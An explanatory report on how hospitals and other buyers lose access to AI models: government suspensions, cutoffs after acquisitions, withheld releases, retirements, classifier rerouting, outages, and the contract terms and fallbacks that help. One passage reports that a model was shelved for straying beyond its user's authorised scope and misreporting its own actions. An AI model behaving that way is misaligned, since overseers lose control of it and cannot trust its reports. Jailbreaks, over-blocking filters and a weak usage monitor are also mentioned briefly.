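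The Commerce Department attached conditions when it lifted the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

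A hospital's access to Fable thus depends partly on an agreement that the hospital is not a party to. If Anthropic breaks its promises to the Commerce Department, its customers could lose the model again. The phrase about changed circumstances would also let the department act even if Anthropic had kept all its promises.

Buyers also have little basis for estimating how likely another order is. Anthropic has acknowledged that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak should lead them to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

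- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it.

Anthropic says the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first two. A shared scale could make a repeat of June less likely by giving officials and vendors a common way to discuss a flaw on the day they learn of it. But the scale is an industry proposal, and the government could still act on a flaw with a low score.

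The risk is greater for buyers outside the United States. According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers called the US government's power over the models a "kill switch". A contract with Anthropic's Irish subsidiary did not protect European customers, because the order covered foreign nationals wherever they were.

### When a supplier changes hands: Cursor

Cursor is a code editor that offers AI models from several developers. In June 2026 Elon Musk's SpaceX, which already owned the OpenAI competitor xAI, agreed to buy the company that makes Cursor for $60 billion in shares. The purchase closed on 14 August, and on 28 August OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November.

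OpenAI could cancel its contract with Cursor because of a change-of-control clause, which lets one party end the contract when the other is acquired. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the custom agreement gave OpenAI only a limited time after the acquisition to cancel. OpenAI probably acted so soon because it might have lost this right if it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved. It gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for.

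OpenAI said it was cutting off Cursor because it could not be confident that SpaceX, Cursor's owner, would keep to its terms. It wrote that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Commercial rivalry may also have played a part, since Musk had sued OpenAI for $150 billion and lost, and OpenAI's models would now be helping a competitor's product. Musk said he "couldn't care less" (Shah and Kalia, *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor, escalating feud with*).

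Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell was more conciliatory. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026), he said Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be neutral infrastructure for its business, and that OpenAI's models accounted for about 5 per cent of its user traffic. Cursor had good reason to reassure its customers, but the figure is plausible because it also offered models from Anthropic, Google and xAI's successor. Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would add computing power for Claude in Cursor.

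Five per cent is also an average. The loss would have ranged from nothing, for a team that worked only with Claude, to everything, for a team that had tuned all its prompts for an OpenAI model. A company that gets AI through another firm's product should therefore ask which model its own staff use, regardless of the supplier's overall figures.

The 12 November cutoff never took effect. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX had renamed the editor Grok Build that week. The agreement includes stronger protections over how OpenAI's models and their outputs can be used. OpenAI also said it would bring its Astra models to more developers and businesses, according to *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok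 Build Access To Its Models* (Reuters, 2026).

Cursor's users kept the models they already had but missed new ones. OpenAI said in its August notice that it would not provide future models to Cursor, and it launched GPT-6 Astra six days later. Cursor appears to have gone without OpenAI's strongest models for almost three months, until the December agreement gave it the whole GPT-6 family. That is a substantial loss when new models come out every few weeks, and a plan that prepared only for 12 November would not have covered it.

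The cutoff was cancelled, so a software company that spent October moving its programmers to another model did unnecessary work, although it could not have known that at the time. As an easier precaution, programmers could have planned to connect their own OpenAI accounts to the editor and pay OpenAI's standard prices. They would then have relied on their own contract with OpenAI instead of Cursor's.

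### The shorter warning at Windsurf

In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, another AI code editor, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had received less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI.

OpenAI acted only after SpaceX owned Cursor, but Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude while OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf was still pending. That deal collapsed in July 2025. The startup Cognition bought what remained of Windsurf that month, and Windsurf regained access to Claude after its customers had gone without it for about six weeks.

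Both vendors acted when a rival was buying, or seemed about to buy, the company that resold their models. A hospital whose records software runs on Claude should therefore watch who might buy the software firm. A sale to a private equity fund would matter little, but after a sale to another AI developer, the hospital could lose access to the model without having changed anything itself.

### Models that vendors hold back

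Customers also plan around models that have not been released. OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to power ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

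The model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done during a task. A hospital that lets an agent work in its records system needs the agent to do both. Such a hospital was probably better off waiting for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, than getting the earlier model on time.

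When OpenAI delayed the original Astra in the summer, it also paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Customers who follow such announcements get some warning that a launch date may slip, but such a delay gives them no claim to the model.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) ties the end of the pause to better filters against misuse, so customers have no date to plan around. Existing models are unaffected. Because the pause applies to general release, Anthropic may still be able to offer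 new models to vetted customers, which would widen the gap between their access and everyone else's.

Governments can also delay releases. While Fable was suspended in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request and postponed its full launch until July. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for developers to offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. OpenAI would have found the request hard to refuse, even though the framework is voluntary, because it came in the same month that the government used export controls against OpenAI's main competitor.

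A withheld release leaves working systems running, but it can harm a hospital that has made decisions expecting a better model, such as promising clinicians a new feature in the autumn. The hospital can avoid most of this harm by approving projects only if they work well enough with a model it can already use.

### Retired models

Vendors also withdraw old models to free computing capacity for new ones, and the notice they give can vary even for the same model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many subscribers complained, and OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave users about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Developers could still use the model through the API on both occasions.

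When a vendor retires a model version, it usually leaves the customer with a newer one that does better on most tests, but the change can still break a working system. A prompt that makes the old model write a short, correctly formatted letter may make the new one add a paragraph of advice, so the hospital has to test the letters again before relying on them. The hospital can prepare for a retirement better than for a government order, since the vendor usually sets the date in advance and offers a replacement. Staff who use a chat application may get much less time to prepare than developers who use the API.

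### Refusals and rerouting

A model can be available all day and still not handle every request itself. For example, Fable passes some requests to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests. It sorts cybersecurity requests into three groups: benign, useful for either attack or defence, and clearly harmful. Its classifiers block the last two groups, plus some requests that are probably benign, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Because of this margin, someone who finds a small gap in the filters is likely to reach only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and accepted that this would frustrate customers.

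A dispute that doesn't involve a customer can still reduce what that customer gets. After Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak and the government responded, Anthropic added a classifier in June that sent more of programmers' ordinary debugging requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged the effect on coding and said it would try to reduce it. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that, days after Fable's return, some users complained that it also refused basic questions in biology, though these individual complaints don't show how common the problem was.

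Even a low rate of rerouting can affect many tasks when an agent sends a long series of requests. Suppose a hospital's programming agent sends 20 requests to complete one job, and each has a 2 per cent chance of going to the weaker model, Opus, instead of Fable. If the chances are independent, all 20 requests would reach Fable in about 67 per cent of jobs (0.98 to the power of 20), and about one job in three would include at least one answer from Opus. In practice, blocked requests tend to cluster in certain kinds of work, so most jobs would run normally while a few, such as fixing a login system, would have requests rerouted repeatedly.

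Anthropic's notices about blocked requests are little help when software runs unattended overnight. A hospital that connects its own software to the API should record which model produced each answer. Otherwise, it may blame its prompts for a drop in quality caused by a change in the vendor's filters.

### Outages

Technical faults usually interrupt access for less time than disputes do, and they come without notice. On 10 June 2025, a fault at OpenAI disrupted ChatGPT and the company's API for more than ten hours. On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users for several hours.

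A single outage can show how bad one day can be, but a buyer has to add up incidents over a year to estimate their rate. Vendors publish incident histories on their status pages, which are a reasonable place to start. However, the vendor decides when an incident begins and how serious it was, and a fault reported as "elevated errors" may have stopped some customers' work completely without affecting others. A buyer such as a hospital gets a better figure by running a trial for a month or two, sending a test request every few minutes and recording the share that fail or take too long.

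A 99.5 per cent annual availability target allows about 44 hours of downtime a year. Spread evenly, that is seven minutes a day, which a doctor writing discharge letters would barely notice, but a single outage of that length would leave the hospital without the service for almost two days. Buyers should therefore ask for the longest single outage as well as the annual percentage.

The June suspension lasted 18 days, or 432 hours, about ten times as long. A hospital that compares vendors only on uptime would miss the largest interruption of 2026.

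A second vendor reduces the risk, but by less than it would if the two vendors' failures were independent. Two services that are each down 0.5 per cent of the time would then both be down for only about 13 minutes a year. The Cloudflare failure disrupted two competing vendors at once because both relied on Cloudflare to carry their traffic. Two models rented through the same cloud company could fail together for the same reason.

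### The cases compared

| Case | Who caused the loss | Notice to customers | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 suspended, June 2026 | US government; Anthropic extended the ban to everyone | None | About 18 days, longer through cloud companies |
| Mythos 5 suspended, June 2026 | US government; Anthropic extended the ban to everyone | None | Two weeks for approved US organisations, longer for others |
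| Existing OpenAI models in Cursor | OpenAI, after SpaceX bought Cursor | 76 days | No loss; OpenAI extended the deadline, then dropped the plan |
| New OpenAI models in Cursor | OpenAI, after SpaceX bought Cursor | Six days before Astra's launch | Almost three months |
| Claude in Windsurf, June 2025 | Anthropic, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf | Less than five days, according to Windsurf | About six weeks |
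| GPT-5.6 limited to vetted partners | OpenAI, at the US government's request | None reported | Until the wider release in July 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | OpenAI, after safety tests | Days before the month of the expected release | Permanent for that version; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |
| Anthropic's pause on general release | Anthropic | None, but existing models are unaffected | No end date |
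| GPT-4o removed from ChatGPT, August 2025 | OpenAI | None | Days, for paying users |
| GPT-4o retired from ChatGPT, February 2026 | OpenAI | About two weeks | Permanent |
| Fable requests sent to Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's classifiers | None beforehand; a message when it happens | One request at a time, for as long as the filter stays |
| OpenAI outage, June 2025 | Technical fault at OpenAI | None | More than ten hours |
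| Cloudflare outage, November 2025 | Technical fault at a shared supplier | None | Several hours |

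## Contract terms and preparations that keep a service running

When a vendor can choose whether to cut off access, a buyer can negotiate for notice and money. A better contract, for example, could have given Windsurf more than five days' notice before it lost access to Claude. But no contract could have kept Fable 5 running after the US government's order in June 2026, because Anthropic would have had to break the law to honour the contract. A buyer needs another model ready for cases like this.

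### Uptime promises in hours

An uptime percentage is easier to judge as hours of downtime.

| Availability | Downtime in a year | Downtime in a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | 43 minutes |
| 99.5% | 43.8 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 99.05% | 83 hours | 6.8 hours |
| 95% | 438 hours | 36 hours |

The 99.05 per cent row shows measured availability. According to Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026), Anthropic reported roughly 99.05 per cent availability for its API over the 90 days to late April 2026, or about 20 hours of disruption. A service that just met a 99.9 per cent target would have had about two hours.

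On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)* set a single uptime target of 99.5 per cent. By 30 June, Google had cut the target to 95 per cent for models it designates for "shorter availability", according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*. A model that lost 18 days to the June suspension but ran perfectly for the rest of the year would have had close to that level of uptime, at 95.1 per cent.

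Cloud companies normally compensate customers for missed targets with credits on later bills. The Bedrock figures below come from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023), and the figures for Microsoft's Azure cloud come from the consultancy Redress Compliance.

| Service | Monthly promise | Credit on the month's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, bought from Anthropic on standard terms | None | None |
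| Amazon Bedrock | 99.9% | 10% below 99.9%, 25% below 99%, 100% below 95% |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | 99.5%, or 95% for some models | 10% below 99.5%, 25% below 99%, 50% below 95% |
| OpenAI models on Azure | 99.9% | 10% below 99.9%, 25% below 99% |

A buyer should check how each vendor defines downtime before comparing uptime percentages. AWS counts a request as failed only if it returns a 500 error, the code for an internal server failure. It also treats any five-minute interval without requests as fully available, so if hospital software stops sending requests during an outage, the measured uptime rises. Sending a small test request every minute avoids this. Google Cloud counts downtime only when more than 5 per cent of valid requests fail for at least five minutes in a row, so if 4 per cent failed steadily all month, the service would officially have had no downtime.

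Redress Compliance warns that Microsoft's promise also doesn't cover slow answers, because it applies only to whether the service answered. On Bedrock, a refusal doesn't count as an error.

The customer also has to claim the credit. AWS requires logs of the failed requests by the end of the second billing cycle after the incident, and Google allows 30 days.

### Whether credits would have covered June

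Suppose a hospital spent $200 a day on Fable 5 through Bedrock and bought nothing else there. In June, it would have spent $600 over about three days before the suspension. Uptime for the month would have been far below 95 per cent, so if the suspension counted as downtime, AWS would have owed the hospital a full $600 credit. If the hospital's doctors wrote 400 letters a day and each took ten minutes longer by hand, they would have lost about 1,200 hours over the 18 days.

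The suspension almost certainly did not count. AWS excludes problems caused by factors outside its reasonable control, and a government order to another company is a clear example. It also measures only models available on Bedrock, which Fable was not. Google's Gemini agreement has the same exclusion for outside causes. Anthropic's direct customers had no credits to claim, and Anthropic accepts no liability for any loss from a suspension. Its general limit on liability also excludes the cost of buying a substitute service.

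Vendors are unlikely to compensate customers for losses caused by government orders, but they can agree to stop charging while a model is unavailable. If a model is unavailable for more than, say, five days for any reason, a buyer should ask for a pause in any fixed fees, the right to spend its minimum commitment on other models, and the right to end the contract without paying the rest of that commitment.

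The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement makes any unpaid minimum commitment due immediately when the contract ends, unless the customer ends it for cause. It also lets a customer leave if an update materially reduces what the service can do, but the customer has only five business days to decide. The customer may still owe the minimum, because the agreement doesn't make clear whether leaving for this reason counts as "for cause".

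### Reserved capacity

Many requests fail because the vendor has more customers than its machines can serve. Customers can sometimes pay for a guaranteed share of that capacity.

OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* describes one such offer. An enterprise customer buys a fixed number of tokens per minute (a token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word) on one specific model version for at least 30 days, and OpenAI promises 99.9 per cent uptime. For GPT-5.4, one unit costs $300 a day and provides 50,000 tokens a minute, with each output token counting as six. If a discharge letter takes 3,000 input tokens of notes and 500 output tokens for the reply, it uses 6,000 tokens. One unit covers about eight such letters a minute and costs $9,000 for the minimum 30 days. Few hospitals discharge patients that fast, so the offer makes more sense for a software firm that serves many hospitals.

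The newest model on OpenAI's price list is GPT-5.5, which is older than every GPT-6 model. Anthropic no longer sells its Priority Tier, and each existing commitment under it applies to a single model version.

A buyer whose reservation is tied to one model version can lose both the model and the money if the vendor withdraws that version. The buyer should ask for the right to move its reservation to another model if that happens. Reserved capacity does not protect the buyer if the vendor suspends its account or recalls the model.

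### Suspension, notice and the chance to cure

Anthropic can suspend a customer for breaking its rules, but also because of an attack on the service or a risk to it, or because one of Anthropic's suppliers has cut Anthropic off. It promises "reasonable efforts" to give written notice, with no minimum period, and to restore access as soon as reasonably possible once the cause is resolved.

If a customer materially breaches the contract, Anthropic gives it 30 days to fix the breach before terminating. But Anthropic can suspend the service on the first day, so a hospital may keep its contract for a month without being able to use the model.

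OpenAI's May 2025 terms were somewhat better for customers. OpenAI agreed to ask the customer to suspend an offending user before doing so itself. If it had to limit the whole service in a security emergency, it promised to make reasonable efforts to keep the restriction narrow. OpenAI had no general right to end the contract mid-term without a reason, but it could do so if a copyright or patent claim threatened the service and it couldn't find a practical workaround.

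A hospital should ask for similar limits. These would require the vendor to suspend the user or project at fault before the whole account, give written reasons, and name a person who must answer an appeal within two working days. The hospital should also ask for at least 180 days' notice of any termination without cause, so that it has time to test a replacement and train staff. In return, the vendor will reasonably expect the hospital to be able to disable one user's access quickly, including at weekends.

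These measures would help in the more common case where an automated system misclassifies a hospital's traffic, but they would not delay a suspension that the law requires.

### Version pinning and retirement

Version pinning is the right to keep using a specific model version for a fixed period. Vendors' standard policies offer only advance notice of a version's retirement.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before publicly released models are retired. Claude Opus 3 customers got just over six months in 2025, but customers have had only 60 to 62 days for every retirement Anthropic has announced since December 2025. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline.

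Anthropic also publishes the earliest date it expects to retire each current model. For Fable 5.1, the model in the hospital's records software, the date is 1 September 2027. Anthropic labels these dates tentative, and they don't apply to Amazon Bedrock, because AWS sets its own schedule. Anthropic emails customers who are actively using a model on its own API, but tells cloud customers to check the dates themselves. A hospital that buys through Amazon should therefore make one person responsible for checking AWS's list each month. Customers with vetted access have even less protection, because the 60-day promise doesn't cover models that Anthropic has never released publicly.

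Pan's *AI Procurement Clauses Your Lawyers Haven't Learned to Ask For Yet* recommends a clause that names the exact model identifier, commits the vendor to keeping that model available for a defined period, and requires notice to a named contact before its behaviour changes. Pan cites a clause proposed in 2026 by the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, that would give agencies access to the old and new versions side by side for 30 days after a major change and 15 days after a minor one. Thirty days is enough to run a set of test letters through both versions, but a hospital that needs a clinical safety committee to approve the change will probably need longer and should ask for 90 days.

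The clause should also cover the filters around the model, because the classifier Anthropic added in June changed what customers got even though they were requesting the same version. A vendor won't agree to freeze its safety filters, but it might agree to notify customers of changes.

Pinning a version offers little protection for anything a vendor labels beta or preview. Anthropic says its beta services are unsuitable for production use, and OpenAI does not promise that its own will run without interruption or ever become generally available.

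### Change of control and transition help

OpenAI used a change-of-control clause to give Cursor notice after SpaceX bought the company. Anthropic's standard terms have no such clause, but Anthropic can end a contract for any reason on 30 days' notice, so it hardly needs one. If somebody buys Anthropic's business, Anthropic can transfer its contracts to the new owner without asking customers. A customer needs Anthropic's consent to transfer its own contract, for example when two hospitals merge.

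For most hospitals, the terms for ending AI service are in a contract between their software supplier and the AI vendor. As The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out, Cursor's users depended on a notice period in a contract they had never seen. A hospital can ask its supplier whether the AI vendor may end the contract if the supplier is sold, and how much notice the vendor must give. The supplier should also promise to pass on any notice within a few days. Because OpenAI withheld new models from Cursor immediately, the hospital should ask whether the notice period covers future models or only existing ones.

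These promises give the hospital time to prepare, but they can't make a vendor supply a competitor indefinitely. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) suggests that Anthropic kept supplying Cursor partly because it values access to SpaceX's computing power. A supplier's access to a model may therefore depend on business with the model's developer that the supplier's customers know nothing about.

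Standard terms give a buyer almost no help with switching vendors. Access to Claude stops when the contract ends. Under its May 2025 terms, OpenAI deletes the customer's content within 30 days of termination, unless the law requires OpenAI to keep it or the parties agree otherwise. A buyer should ask for three to six months of continued service at the old price after the contract ends, except where the law forbids it, and for an export of its logs and settings in a format that other software can read. A hospital that has paid to fine-tune a model (train it further on the hospital's own examples) should keep those examples, because it will need them to tune the next one.

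### The EU Data Act

Since September 2025, the Data Act has given cloud customers in the European Union the right to switch providers on two months' notice and move their digital assets within 30 days, according to The Next Web. From January 2027, providers will no longer be allowed to charge for switching.

It is unclear whether the rules apply to AI models. The Act defines cloud services broadly enough that access to a model through an API might count, but nobody has ruled on the question. A European hospital can write the same periods into its contract rather than wait for a ruling.

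Even if the Act applies, its switching rules are for customers who choose to leave. They would help a hospital whose vendor demanded a year's notice or, after January 2027, charged for handing over the hospital's data. They add less for customers who buy directly from Anthropic, since they can already end the contract at any time. A hospital that switched could take its prompts and records but not the model, so it would still have to find and test another.

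The Act's switching rules don't help a customer whose vendor decides to stop providing the service. Cursor's contract set a notice period, but The Next Web found no statutory one to back it up, so a European programmer who used OpenAI's models through Cursor had no right under these rules to keep them longer. EU financial firms have separate duties to plan how they would leave important suppliers.

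### Building a fallback

A fallback model takes over when the first model is unavailable or refuses a request. Usually, a small program called a gateway or router sits between the organisation's software and the vendors. On the evening of 12 June, a hospital's request to Fable would have failed, but the gateway could have sent the same notes to Claude Opus 4.8, and the doctor would have received a letter a few seconds late.

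After a server error or a timeout, the gateway should retry once or twice and then switch. A "not found" error usually means that the model is no longer available, so the gateway should switch immediately and alert someone. Anthropic returns this error for retired models, and Google Cloud typically does too.

Refusals are harder to handle. If the gateway automatically passes every refused request to a second vendor, that vendor may receive many requests that look like misuse, and the hospital could lose its second account as well. Having a person review refusals before adding a gateway rule for a particular kind of refusal is safer.

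Switching vendors sends patient notes to a different company, so the hospital also needs a business associate agreement with that company and a decision about data retention before the first model fails. It should check the limits on its account with the second vendor too. If a popular model disappears, many other customers will be looking for a replacement at the same time, and a new account may not be able to handle a full day's letters.

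Prompts and tests are easier to move if the hospital keeps them in its own files. OpenAI stored reusable prompts for customers and provided tools for testing models. In June 2026 it announced that it would shut down both services on 30 November, and told customers to move their prompts into their own code.

A prompt that works on one model can fail on another without producing an error. Speed, refusals and the formatting of structured data can all change in this way (Private DevOps, 2026). Other differences stop the request. For example, newer Claude models reject any request that changes the "temperature" setting, which controls how much the wording varies. Software written for an older model may therefore fail as soon as the gateway switches to a newer one.

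Tests should come from the organisation's real work. A hospital could take 200 past cases, remove the patients' names, and check whether each model lists the right drugs and doses. If a model makes a serious mistake in 1 per cent of cases, a test of 200 cases has an 87 per cent chance of catching at least one mistake, compared with 39 per cent for a test of 50. Pan recommends running such tests every week and setting an alert for changes in the results.

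A switching drill checks for problems that tests miss, such as expired passwords and staff who don't know whom to call. Once a quarter, the hospital could turn off its main model for a working day and record how long the switch takes and how many letters doctors have to correct. It could also send 5 per cent of letters to the fallback all year round. At 400 letters a day, that is 20 a day, enough to reveal a broken connection within hours.

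Companies that use AI through another firm's product can't build any of this themselves unless the product allows it. Cursor's users could have connected their own OpenAI accounts, but IDC notes that they would have lost Cursor's built-in model selection, billing and routing for those models.

### Failures that fallbacks share

A fallback is useful only if it keeps working when the main model fails. Two vendors that are each available 99.5 per cent of the time would be down together for about 13 minutes a year if their failures were independent. If a tenth of each vendor's downtime has a shared cause, such as a common network supplier, the figure rises to about four and a half hours.

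Customers often start by using a second region, another group of data centres belonging to the same cloud company. Pingoru's *Microsoft Foundry (Azure AI) Outage History* records a fault that reduced the availability of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on Azure for about 20 hours on 9 and 10 March 2026. It affected seven regions at once, in Australia, South Korea, the United States and Europe. Pingoru counts only 10 hours 20 minutes of downtime for all seven Azure AI outages since January. The total apparently leaves out this incident, the longest on the page, because Microsoft's review of it appeared in April and Pingoru logged no duration.

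Renting the same model from a second cloud company helps if one cloud fails, but not if the model is recalled. The June order applied to the model itself, so a hospital that rented Fable from both Amazon and Google would have lost it on both. An older model from the same vendor, such as Opus 4.8, would have been a more useful backup that evening.

| Fallback | Helps with | Does not help with |
|---|---|---|
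| Same model in another region | A fault in one group of data centres | A fault in the model's software, a suspended account, a recall |
| Same model on another cloud | A cloud outage, suspension by one cloud company | A recall or retirement by the developer |
| Older model from the same vendor | A recall of the newer model | A vendor-wide outage, a suspended account |
| Model from a second US vendor | An outage, dispute or recall at the first vendor | Shared network suppliers, US action against both vendors |
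| Open-weight model on the buyer's own machines | Everything above | Faults in the buyer's own systems, laws against using the model |

Two American vendors are subject to the same government, which in June 2026 suspended Fable and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A hospital that lost Fable therefore couldn't replace it with OpenAI's newest model, but it could still use OpenAI's existing models, and an older one would have been good enough for writing letters. The government could still restrict several vendors' existing models at once, for example if it decided that every model above a certain level of ability was dangerous. Using a vendor in another country would reduce that risk, provided the vendor didn't rent its machines from an American cloud company.

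### Open-weight models as a fallback

Running an open-weight model on a hospital's own machines is the strongest form of version pinning, because nobody outside the hospital can switch the model off or retire it.

The best open-weight models, mostly from Chinese developers, are some months behind the best closed ones in capability. How much this matters depends on the task. If a hospital was satisfied with the discharge letters its model wrote a year ago, an open-weight model that has since caught up with that model can probably write them now. The gap matters more for work that only the newest models do well, such as long unsupervised programming jobs, where the realistic fallback may be to postpone the work. A hospital whose rules forbid Chinese models will have fewer to choose from and may have to accept a wider gap.

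The hospital should run its 200 test cases through the open-weight model and count the letters doctors would have to correct, because general test scores are a poor guide to this decision. The model may be good enough for routine discharges but not for patients with a dozen prescriptions. Doctors can then write the difficult letters themselves until the main model is available again.

The hospital also needs hardware. Buying a server in advance is more dependable than planning to rent one when something goes wrong, because other organisations that lost the same model would be trying to rent machines too. A smaller model that fits on the server will be more use in an emergency than a larger one the hospital has nowhere to run. Staff have to install security updates and include the model in the regular drills. A hospital without people who can do this would probably do better with a second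 vendor and a good template for writing letters by hand.

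## Usage restrictions: who decides what the customer may do

Anthropic and OpenAI decide which uses of their models to permit, and they forbid some legal ones. A hospital can therefore have a working model and a good fallback but no right to use either for a particular job. The customer accepts these limits along with the contract, often before anyone has compared them with what its staff plan to do.

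### Purposes, users and conditions

Vendors restrict what customers use a model for, who may use it, and what they must do when they use it.

A hospital buying an AI system mainly needs to check which lawful uses the vendor forbids, since it has no need for prohibited uses such as designing nerve agents. OpenAI's Usage Policies of October 2025 forbid political campaigning and lobbying, so a hospital that asks ChatGPT to write to legislators about its funding may be breaking the rules. Anthropic once had a similarly broad ban, but in September 2025 it narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive political activity and the targeting of voters, so its rules may allow the same letter.

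Both vendors serve only the countries on their published lists. In September 2025 Anthropic also excluded companies that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not serve, such as China. This exclusion applies wherever the customer operates.

Ownership can be hard to work out. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 per cent of a Singapore fund, which owns 60 per cent of a hospital group in Spain. Multiplying the two stakes gives 36 per cent, which is below the limit. But the Chinese company controls the fund, and through it the hospitals. Anthropic's stated concern was control from abroad, so the hospital group should assume it is excluded unless Anthropic confirms otherwise in writing.

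Vendors also exclude competitors, mostly by restricting what customers may build. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using the service to build a competing product or train a competing model, and OpenAI has a similar rule about its models' outputs. A hospital that trains an open-weight fallback model on 5,000 letters drafted by Claude might be breaking its contract, even though it owns the letters. A model that only writes discharge letters hardly competes with Claude, but the hospital would be unwise to rely on its own interpretation of "competing".

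Some terms allow a use only if the customer takes an extra step, most often a check by a qualified person. Anthropic's September 2025 Usage Policy requires a professional to review medical, legal, insurance and certain other high-risk outputs before anyone acts on them or sends them out, and the customer must disclose that it used AI. These requirements apply to consumer-facing uses, not to dealings between businesses. OpenAI's October 2025 policies require a licensed professional to be involved in tailored medical or legal advice, and forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, insurance and medicine without human review. Customers who are vetted for access to otherwise blocked abilities accept stricter conditions.

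### Checking a hospital's plans against the rules

The hospital should describe each use in a sentence that covers who sends the request, what data it contains, who reads the answer and who makes the final decision, because a description like "We will use AI in patient care" is too vague to check. The hospital can then compare each sentence with the current policies. The table does this for seven uses, based on the 2025 policies described above.

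| Intended use | Restriction that applies | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting discharge letters that a doctor checks and signs | Professional review of medical content | Allowed |
| A chatbot that tells patients what their symptoms may mean | Professional involvement; disclosure of AI use | Forbidden if no clinician is involved |
| Ranking applicants for nursing jobs | Human review of employment decisions | Allowed if a person really decides |
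| Writing to legislators about hospital funding | OpenAI's ban on lobbying | Lawful, but forbidden by OpenAI |
| Training an in-house model on the vendor's outputs | Ban on competing models | Unclear |
| Use by a foreign clinic that the hospital part-owns | Country list, ownership rule | Depends on where the clinic is and who else owns it |
| Testing the hospital's own network for weaknesses | Rules and filters on hacking | Allowed in part; may need vetted access |

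The hospital should ask the vendor about the unclear uses before signing. It should also check whether its staff's actual working practices meet the conditions on the conditional uses. For example, if ranking job applicants requires human review, a manager who approves 300 rankings in an hour is doing very little of it.

A model may refuse a use that the vendor's policy permits. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how this happened in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. A hospital laboratory that studies dangerous infections could have the same problem, so it should test its real prompts during a trial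 period as well as read the policy.

### A contract with two restrictions

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had much more bargaining power than a hospital. It and the intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

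Anthropic wrote a separate usage policy for this work, with fewer restrictions than its commercial one. It allowed the department to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic could not enforce either restriction by technical means. According to the court, the company could not directly see how the department used the model. Claude Gov's monitoring tool recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything. The restrictions do not seem to have alarmed the department at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

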